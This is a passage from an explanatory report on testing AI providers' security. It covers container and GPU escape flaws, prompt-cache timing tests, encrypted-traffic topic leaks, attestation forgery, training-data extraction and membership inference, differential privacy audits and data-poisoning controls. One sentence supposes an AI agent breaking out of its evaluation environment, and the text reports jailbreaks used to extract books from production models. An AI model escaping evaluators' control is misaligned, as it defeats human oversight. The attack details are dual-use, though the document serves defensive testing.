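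The test must count legitimate users blocked by mistake. Anthropic says its extraction classifiers wrongly block under 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. At ten million legitimate requests a day, that could mean up to 10,000 blocked by mistake. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document gives no such rate. Without one, a reader can't tell how much of the drop in successful attacks came from refusing more ordinary requests.

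Figures from real traffic are harder to interpret than those from an imitation campaign, where the testers know which accounts are hostile. OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026. Either better detection or more attackers could explain the rise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that copiers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data than before. That estimate can include only the copiers Anthropic has recognised, and a campaign that sends four requests from each account is among the hardest to recognise.

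## Tests of isolation on shared hardware

Cloud providers usually run many customers' work on the same servers and GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing for AI), and rely on isolation controls to keep those customers apart. If isolation fails, one customer may be able to read another's prompts, copy their training data or change their models. Limits on accounts and queries do not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker reaches the model through the machine it runs on. The attacker could be an ordinary customer, someone with a stolen account, or an AI agent that breaks out of the environment where evaluators are testing it.

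### Breaking out of a container

Many providers run each customer's programs in a container, which has its own files but shares the host computer's operating system with other containers. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which usually makes it harder to break out of.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, describes a serious flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. When a container started, the toolkit ran a setup program that had full control of the host but inherited settings from the container. A malicious customer could use those settings to take over the host and reach the data and models of everyone else on it. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, and owners who couldn't upgrade immediately could turn off the faulty setup step. Because the attack is delivered in a container, it also works on machines that can't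 be reached from the internet. An outside scan would miss many vulnerable hosts, so a provider has to check the toolkit version on every GPU machine.

How much an attacker gains by escaping depends on what the host can reach. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes trying an earlier flaw in the same toolkit on two hosting services. The toolkit checked that file locations were safe before using them, but an attacker could redirect them between the check and the use. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.16.2. At Replicate, the host held a password to a central database of queued jobs, which would have let an attacker read other customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean, the host held powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and these exposed models, source code and customers' secrets.

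A provider can test for this problem without waiting for the next container flaw. It gives the testers control of one host, as if they had already escaped from a container, and places a marker file in a second test account on another machine. If the testers can read the marker, a single container flaw could expose customers across the service.

Wiz's *SAPwned* reports a test that began with an ordinary customer account on SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. Customers can run their own code there, so the researchers didn't need a flaw to get started. A network filter blocked their program from reaching SAP's internal systems. The platform didn't allow the program to run as administrator, but it did allow it to run under the filter's user identity, which was exempt from the filter's rules. Once past the filter, the researchers needed no login to reach file shares with customers'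 code and training data, or to use a management server that gave them control of the whole cluster.

SAP fixed the first flaw in February 2024. Wiz bypassed the fix 12 days later using two new flaws, and SAP finished fixing all the flaws in May. Wiz concluded that stronger protection on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

Attackers can also get from one customer's environment into another's by stealing credentials. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes a Google feature that lets a hosted notebook run with a real user's identity. Tenable found a way to steal the credentials behind that identity and take over accounts in other organisations. An isolation test should therefore cover the credentials a notebook holds as well as the boundary around it.

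Faults in the GPU need separate tests because upgrading the container software doesn't remove them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses parts of memory until bits stored nearby change. NVIDIA had advised worried owners to switch on error correction, which detects and repairs such changes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that University of Toronto researchers bypassed this protection in 2026 on four workstation cards, giving an ordinary program full control of the computer.

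Researchers at the university used another attack, GPUBreach, to take over a test computer in under 20 seconds, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. By changing one instruction in an NVIDIA library, they also cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80 per cent to roughly zero, with almost no effect on response time. A provider that monitors only speed would miss this sabotage, but could detect it by regularly testing the models on inputs with known answers. Data-centre GPUs differ from workstation cards, so providers should run these attacks on their own hardware before deciding whether it is vulnerable.

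### A statistical test for shared caches

Customers on shared hardware can learn about each other even if nobody escapes their isolated environment. Many services cache recent work so that they can respond faster to a prompt that begins the same way as an earlier one. If customers share the cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test for this. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is that nothing the first account sends affects how quickly the service responds to the second. They collected two sets of response times:

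1. For the "miss" set, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which the cache almost certainly didn't contain, and measured the time to the first token of the answer.
2. For the "hit" set, one account sent a random prompt up to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent and a different ending, and they timed that response.

They repeated each procedure 250 times in random order. Without a shared cache, the two sets should differ only by chance. To compare them, Gu and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

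*D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]*

Here *F(t)* is the share of responses that arrived within *t* seconds. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. With 250 response times in each set, it is roughly e^(−250*D*²). A gap of 10 percentage points gives a p-value of about 0.08, which could easily be chance. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10^-8, which corresponds to a gap of about 27 points, so a false accusation is very unlikely. They set an even stricter limit when they ran several tests on one service.

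The table gives p-values for three of the services, using accounts with no connection to each other.

| Service | After 1 request from the first account | After 25 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate, Llama 3 | 8.6 × 10^-150 | Not needed |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10^-19 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.24 | 0.87 |

Every response in Replicate's "hit" set was faster than every response in its "miss" set, which gives the smallest p-value possible with sets of this size. OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, would have passed a test that sent only one earlier request, possibly because its requests go to several servers with separate caches and one request would prepare only one of them.

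In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of 17 providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. They found that Anthropic shared its cache only within an organisation. This matched Anthropic's documentation, which is some evidence that the test works. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model.

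The test can miss a cache, so a high p-value doesn't prove that none exists. DeepSeek's service reported that it was using a cache, but the test found no significant difference in response times (p = 0.75). This did not hide a leak between customers, because DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

An attacker also has to guess the beginning of a prompt before they can check whether someone sent it. Gu and colleagues couldn't extract unknown prompts token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional matching token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, since the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. A prompt that follows a standard form, with only a few personal details added, would be easier to guess. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak and probably keeps most of the speed gained from caching.

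Each test of a chat model with 25 earlier requests cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at the prices of the time. A customer could afford to repeat the test every month, which is worthwhile because a provider can change its caching without telling anyone.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who watches the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can also learn about a conversation without decrypting it. Many AI services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of each piece visible.

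*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the traffic and tested them on unseen versions of the question. For 17 of 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how often its alarms are correct.

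McDonald and Bar Or also estimated performance for a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without a false alarm. The sample was too small to establish this. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test and none had caused a false alarm, the actual rate of false alarms could still have been as high as one in 3,900, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, if a classifier found a fifth of the target conversations, only about 7 per cent of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

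The researchers tested adding random text to each piece, sending several tokens together, and mixing in fake packets. These defences worked poorly on GPT-4o mini, where each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 points. The researchers still judged that random padding probably made the attack impractical with the methods of the time. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, while other providers declined or never replied. All the published scores predate the fixes. Customers can repeat the test on their own traffic using the researchers' published code.

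### Encrypted memory and attestation

Container and cache tests check whether one customer can attack another, but a customer may also want protection from the provider. Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted with keys that the cloud operator doesn't have. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. A developer could use it to run its weights on a rented computer without trusting the computer's owner with them.

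The customer checks the arrangement through attestation. When the protected program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the customer verifies separate reports from the processor and the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed.

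An evaluator should verify that:

- both signatures trace back to the manufacturers
- the fingerprint matches software that someone has reviewed
- the reports contain a random number the evaluator has just sent, so they aren't old copies
- the firmware is current and debug mode, which can expose memory, is off
- the processor and the GPU are in the same computer.

The evaluator should also try to make each check fail, for example by changing one line of the software or submitting an old report. If the system still releases the key that decrypts the weights, it is not enforcing that check.

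Protection also depends on the hardware generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypts transfers between the CPU and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The later B100 encrypts all three.

### What the signature leaves out

In 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that a computer can pass these checks without protecting anything (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They put a small device between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000. The amateurs in RAND's lowest security level could afford that, although they would also need access to the server and considerable skill.

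The attack worked because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always encrypts the same way. The researchers matched repeated patterns to recover a secret signing key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for any computer. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own and ran AI software without protection while passing attestation.

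Both processor makers replied that their products don't promise to resist such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its similar position. In its response to two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) advised customers to understand how the computers they trust are physically protected. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but a signed report contains no evidence that the computer is in one.

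In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that makes a server's memory ignore new data. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel machines, they used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two attacks that expose data in AMD's protected virtual machines, which customers buy to guard against malicious hosts. One attack, Mior, also lets such a host change memory and forge reports.

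Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a connection so that the customer verifies a genuine attestation report from a legitimate server but sends data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. An evaluator should therefore attempt this redirection as well as check the report.

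### What a customer can check

| Claim | What the customer can do alone | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Customers don't share a prompt cache | Run the timing test from two unrelated accounts | The cache design, because the test can miss sharing |
| Traffic doesn't reveal topics | Record and classify their own traffic | Nothing for the test, but only the provider can add most defences |
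| The intended software runs in encrypted memory | Verify the reports and try to make the checks fail | Source code and a way to reproduce the fingerprint |
| Other customers can't break out | Very little without permission to attack | Permission, software versions and a test that starts from a compromised host |
| Nobody can tamper with the hardware | Nothing remotely | A list of its processors, proof of their location and access for inspectors |

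A customer with a list of the data centre's processors can refuse reports from any other machine, including reports signed with a key stolen from a computer elsewhere. The list would not stop an employee who can open one of the listed servers, so someone still has to test the building's locks, guards and access records.

Customers who can't get permission for a break-out test can rent whole servers instead of sharing them. This keeps other customers off the machine, but they all still share the provider's internal network and management systems, which the Wiz researchers used to take over SAP's cluster.

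## Tests of whether a model reveals its training data

A trained model can reveal its training data even if the data store and the hardware are secure. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and for some passages the effect is strong enough that the model can reproduce them word for word. Researchers call this memorisation.

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes a small demonstration in which researchers added one sentence containing a US social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a language model on the combined text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole dataset, and the researchers stopped training once its performance on new text stopped improving.

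A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without repeating it, because models often respond slightly differently to data they were trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) used these differences to work out which records were in a training set. One of its datasets held hospital discharge records, so knowing that someone's record was included reveals something about their health.

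| Test | What the tester starts with | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary test | Made-up secrets added before training | The model memorises records of that kind | Real records may be easier or harder to memorise |
| Extraction | The openings of real training passages | Someone with the opening can get the rest | Other prompts might draw out more |
| Membership inference | A complete record and the model's scores for it | The record was probably in the training data | False alarms are hard to measure |
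| Differential privacy audit | Canaries, some of which the tester leaves out at random | The leak is at least a certain size | A weak attack gives a falsely reassuring figure |

### Canaries and exposure

To run a canary test, the tester chooses a format, such as "The door code is" followed by six digits, fills in random digits and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, they calculate how probable the model makes the true sentence and each of the alternatives with a different code. The position of the true code in this list is its rank, and the result of the test is its exposure:

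*exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank)*

There are a million six-digit codes, so a code that ranks first has an exposure of log2(1,000,000) − log2(1), or about 19.9 bits. A code that ranks 1,000th has about 10 bits, and one in the middle of the list has one bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A code the model never saw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching 10 bits, so a tester who plants 1,000 canaries should expect about one such score even if the model has memorised nothing.

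Exposure can detect memorisation that does not show in the model's output. In another experiment in *The Secret Sharer*, a nine-digit canary ranked first among a billion candidates, but a tester who asked the model to finish the sentence "The random number is" would have missed it. The most probable next digit was 0, and the canary began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also compares the true code with alternatives, to detect slight increases in its probability when generated answers do not reveal it.

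The tester has to train the test model exactly as the final model will be trained, because changing the settings can change how much it memorises. Planting some canaries once and others tens or hundreds of times is also useful, because it shows how many repetitions a secret needs before it leaks. Google applied the method to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the private emails of millions of users.

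The choice of canary affects the result. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a 12-billion-parameter Google model on emails from the energy company Enron. They put 3,000 canaries of each type in the training data and held back another 3,000 of each for comparison. The easiest canaries to detect were texts that a language model had written at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Strings of purely random tokens gave a weaker signal when they appeared fewer than 30 times, so a tester who used only those could have underestimated the leak.

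Mitchell and colleagues also tested synthetic data, which organisations sometimes release in place of sensitive records. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on these and tested it for the original canaries. The second model could still complete some of them, so synthetic data isn't necessarily safe, though releasing only the synthetic emails leaked much less than releasing the model.

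### Extracting training text

Unlike canary tests, which use invented records, extraction tests use real ones. The tester usually takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50. Some developers also count approximate matches, such as those that differ by no more than 10 per cent.

Google reported exact matches for fewer than 0.1 per cent of samples in *Gemma 2* (2024). *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report still lower rates for later models, and Google's detection tools found no personal information in the text those models had memorised. Even a low rate can mean a lot of memorised text. The largest Gemma 2 model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, enough for 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 130 million memorised passages if the sample were representative.

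A match doesn't always mean that the model memorised the passage, since a good model can complete a predictable sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries dated after the data was collected. With continuations of ten tokens, the model matched 7.54 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the others, so about a quarter of the apparent leaks could be predictable text that the model hadn't memorised. With 50 tokens, it matched 0.74 per cent of the training passages and only one of the others, and that one repeated text from the training data. Testers should therefore use long continuations and run the same test on similar text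 the model hasn't seen.

Anyone who has the weights can calculate the exact probability that the model will produce a passage, without generating text until it appears. Cooper and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*. They used a newer book by the same author to measure how probable prose can be when the model was not trained on it, and concluded that the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. However, the model would produce the least probable memorised passage only about once in 10^21 attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, a user would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could extract 12.3 per cent of the book word for word.

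Commercial services add safeguards against copying training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these services in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered almost word for word in their best run with each model.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers need a jailbreak? |
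|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 per cent or less. A private record that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to extract than a famous novel that people quote all over the internet.

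### The likelihood-ratio attack

Membership inference can detect weaker traces than extraction, because the tester already has the whole record and only asks whether the model trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood-ratio attack, one of the strongest methods. In its full form, the tester:

1. trains many reference models on random selections of similar data, so that some include the record and others don't
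2. measures each model's loss on the record, a number that is lower when the model makes the text more probable
3. fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that included the record and another to the losses of those that didn't
4. measures the target model's loss, *s*, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point.

The result is the likelihood ratio:

*Λ = p(s | record included) / p(s | record left out)*

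A ratio of 20 means that the observed loss is 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data. Fitting the curves separately for each record matters because some text is easier to predict. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that attacks without this adjustment can't reliably distinguish an easy record outside the training data from a hard one in it. A tester who uses a single threshold for all records might flag a common proverb and overlook an unusual medical note.

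Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on 10,000 records from the training data and 10,000 others. The first flags 5,100 of the training records and 4,900 of the others. The second flags 200 training records and none of the others. Both give the right answer for 51 per cent of the records, but the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, whereas the second exposes 200 people with no false alarms. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1 per cent. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure, and their own attack was ten times as powerful by the same measure.

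### Results on language models

For years it was unclear whether membership inference worked poorly on language models because the attacks were weak or because the models revealed little. Strong attacks need many reference models, which are expensive to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Each had between 10 million and one billion parameters and up to 50 million web texts as training data. Each attack used 128 reference models.

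They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained models in the usual way, with a single pass through a suitable amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, so the attack worked but was unreliable. Ten passes over the same data made it more effective, raising the AUC to 0.797 for one model.

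Membership inference and extraction also found different records. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest in one membership inference attack, 713 were in the training data. Even the easiest of these to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A developer therefore needs to run both tests, because an extraction test alone could miss records whose presence in the training data an attacker can detect.

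*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic training run. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) had released OLMo 2 1B with everything needed to repeat its training. The researchers repeated a stage of 50 billion tokens, but inserted one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. AI2's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, served as an almost perfect reference.

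For documents that were new to the model and appeared once, the AUC was 0.767. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the attack caught only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. At those rates, if one in 500 of the documents under suspicion had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of the documents it flagged would be false positives. A refined score raised the share caught to 8.8 per cent. Results varied widely by type of document. With a separate threshold for each type, the attack caught 52 per cent of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers.

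Repetition made papers much easier to detect:

| Times the paper appeared | Inserted papers caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The rates for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs. The effect of a document also faded as training continued. Documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect. A developer that releases earlier versions of a model should test those too, since they may reveal more than the final one. The later training that turned the model into an assistant left 89 per cent of the average effect.

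A group of documents is much easier to detect than a single one because many small effects add up. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. To do as well, they needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with an earlier published version of the model. Someone trying to show that a developer used a whole archive therefore has a better chance than someone trying to show that it used one letter.

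### Flawed benchmarks

Many earlier studies reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. They often used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. WikiMIA, for example, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023. A test can separate these groups by subject and vocabulary without detecting whether the model trained on them.

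*SoK* (2024) checked six datasets for this problem with a program that counted words, without using a language model. All six had strong differences between members and non-members, which undermined the claims that studies had based on them.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer benchmark by matching the two groups on text quality, date and vocabulary where they could. A word-counting program scored 0.50 on it, no better than chance. The best of the 18 attacks they tried averaged 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the scores of attacks that don't learn from labelled examples changed by up to 0.42, more than the gap between chance and most published results.

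Even 0.68 may overstate how well these attacks work, because Shi and colleagues did not match texts by how hard they were to predict. When Banaei and colleagues did, the best attack without a reference model scored 0.566. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of text, so the difference in matching may not explain the whole gap. Before trusting a published attack, a tester should check whether a program with no access to the model can get a similar score.

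### Can a test prove that a developer used a record?

Authors and publishers would like to use membership inference as evidence in court. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is statistically unsound. An author has to show that the test would be unlikely to give a positive result if the developer had not used their book. To measure that, they would need to know how the same model would score the book if it had been trained on all the same data except the book. An outsider doesn't know the full training set and can't afford to retrain the model.

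Similar books are an imperfect substitute. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks frequently flag near neighbours of training records too. A developer could use these false alarms to discredit the test in front of a jury. In the experiment with OLMo 2, training on the inserted papers also made other scientific papers more probable, and this side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. Someone who compared the score of a paper left out of training with the scores of unrelated texts could have wrongly concluded that the model was trained on it.

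Cooper and colleagues reply that, for extraction, comparing the suspect text with matched unseen text can keep the rate of false accusations below a level chosen in advance. Their guarantee requires comparison texts that are similar to the suspect text and that the model has not seen. Such texts are hard to find for an old author like Arthur Conan Doyle, because there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by him. A looser comparison, such as with other mystery stories, supports only a weaker claim.

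Zhang and colleagues agree with the other side that extraction is sound evidence. They also accept canaries and watermarks, which are hidden marks in training data. A canary avoids the problem of the missing comparison because its owner picks it at random. If a publisher chooses one of a million possible codes and the developer never uses the text, the true code has a one in a million chance of ranking first among them. Canaries are probably the best option for future publications, but they can't help with books already published without them.

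A developer testing its own model has an easier task than a claimant in court. The developer knows which records it used and can leave some out at random, so it can measure the test's false positive rate directly.

### Auditing differential privacy

A test covers only the attacks that someone tries. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what any attack can learn about one person. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets that differ only by the addition or removal of one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

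*P(result in S, with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the data) + δ*

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. With ε = 2 and δ near zero, no result can be more than 7.4 times as likely with a person's data as without it. Developers achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights at each training step, then adding random noise.

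An auditor checks the guarantee with canaries. Let *S* be all the results in which the auditor's test flags a particular canary. The probability of *S* is the TPR if the canary was in the training data and the FPR if it wasn't. The definition then becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ. Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives the formula in *Canaries in the Bank* (2026):

*ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)*

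Suppose an auditor includes 1,000 canaries and excludes another 1,000. The test flags 100 of the included ones and 10 of the excluded ones, so the TPR is 10 per cent and the FPR is 1 per cent. If δ is close to zero, the point estimate of ε is ln(10), or about 2.3. Chance may have inflated this estimate, so the auditor uses the less favourable ends of the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are about 8.2 per cent for the TPR and 1.8 per cent for the FPR. This gives ln(8.2 / 1.8), so at 95 per cent confidence ε is at least about 1.5. If the developer had promised an ε of no more than 1, the auditor would have strong evidence of a mistake.

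These confidence intervals assume that the 2,000 results are independent, as they would be if each came from a separate training run, but canaries in the same run can affect one another. Older audits avoided this problem by training hundreds of models, which is far too expensive for a large model.

Steinke and colleagues proved that a single training run can be enough. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and gives every canary a score. They then guess "included" for the highest scores, may also guess "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest. If δ is zero, the guarantee limits each guess's chance of being right to e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 88 per cent for ε = 2. The researchers showed that the auditor may treat the guesses as if they were independent, each with at most that chance of being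 right. If an auditor with about 2,000 canaries guesses "included" for the top 110 and gets 100 right, ε is at least about 1.7 at 95 per cent confidence.

Steinke and colleagues tested an image-recognition model with access to its weights at every stage of training. They found that ε was at least 1.8, while the mathematical proof put it at no more than 4. One-run audits with access to only the finished model tend to give much lower figures, according to *UniAud* (2025), and may understate the risk.

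A result above the guaranteed ε means either the proof or the software is wrong. The software has to select examples at random, limit each one's influence separately and add the right amount of noise, and a fault in any of these steps can increase the leak. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports an audit that found such faults. A result below the guaranteed ε is weaker evidence that both are correct, because the canaries may just have been poor. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), better-designed canaries for image models raised one method's lower bounds several-fold.

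The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on the unit it protects. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with one billion parameters, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate sequence. By the usual rule for groups, the ε for seven copies together is 14. That would allow a result to be 1.2 million times as likely with the document as without it, so the guarantee offers almost no assurance for a document repeated seven times.

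### What the results change

If canaries leak when they appear eight times but not when they appear once, the developer should first remove duplicates from the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier research in which memorisation increased with repetition, model size and prompt length. Of these, repetition is the easiest to reduce without making the product less useful. The developer should also look for near-copies, because a letter with a new date at the top gives the model almost the same text to memorise. Removing duplicates would also make a guarantee like VaultGemma's more meaningful.

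If an extraction test produces phone numbers or medical details, the developer needs to filter its training data better. Google already filters some personal information out of the data for its Gemma models. Filtering helps only with the next training run, since deleting a record from the data store doesn't remove its effect on existing weights. The developer also has to decide whether the leak is serious enough to withdraw the current model and train a new one.

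Adding noise during training is the strongest remedy when a model leaks even records that appear only once in its training data, but it makes the model less capable. Google trained VaultGemma this way and detected no memorisation in a test with about a million training passages. VaultGemma answered 11 per cent of questions correctly in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40 per cent for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy on AI topics was 43 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. Google trained Gemma 3 with a newer method, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

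Some developers add noise only during fine-tuning. This can be sensible if the original training data is public and only the fine-tuning data is sensitive. However, it does not protect secrets that the model memorised earlier, and customers may wrongly assume that a "private" model protects all its training data.

Output filters are the quickest fix because they need no retraining. The developer compares each answer with protected text and blocks matches. A filter that looks only for exact copies will miss a passage with a few changed words, so testers should count approximate matches too. They should also retry the requests that extracted training data before the filter was added, and similar ones, through every interface. Filters offer no protection if someone steals the weights, so records that must stay secret even then have to be protected before and during training.

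## Tests of protection against tampering with training data and models

Preventing leaks does not protect against someone putting false or malicious records into the training data. This data poisoning can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can also alter the finished weights or replace them with another file.

### What each control can stop

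| Control | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Changes by accounts with no reason to make them | Bad records from someone with permission |
| Hashes and signatures | Changes made after someone hashed or signed the file | Anything already wrong at that point |
| Provenance records | Data and models of unknown origin | False content from a known source |
| Filters | Spam, duplicates and badly formed records | Well-written records with false content |
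| Supplier review | Suppliers with weak security or poor checks on staff | A dishonest worker at a careful supplier |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to the holder of a secret key. *Sentry* (2025) argues for checking integrity at every step from data collection to deployment, because attackers can target any of them. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, add that a download site's own security stops protecting a file once someone copies it to a mirror or another host. A signature copied along with the file still works there.

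A provenance record describes where a file came from and how it was made. Under SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains, the record covers the system that built the file, the build instructions and the hashes of the ingredients, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Plain ingredient lists contain less and, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, don't show who or what introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it.

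To test provenance records, an assessor can pick a training record at random and ask staff to trace it to its source. The assessor then picks a source and asks for every model trained on it. The developer will need that list of models quickly if the source turns out to be poisoned.

### Checking content at download

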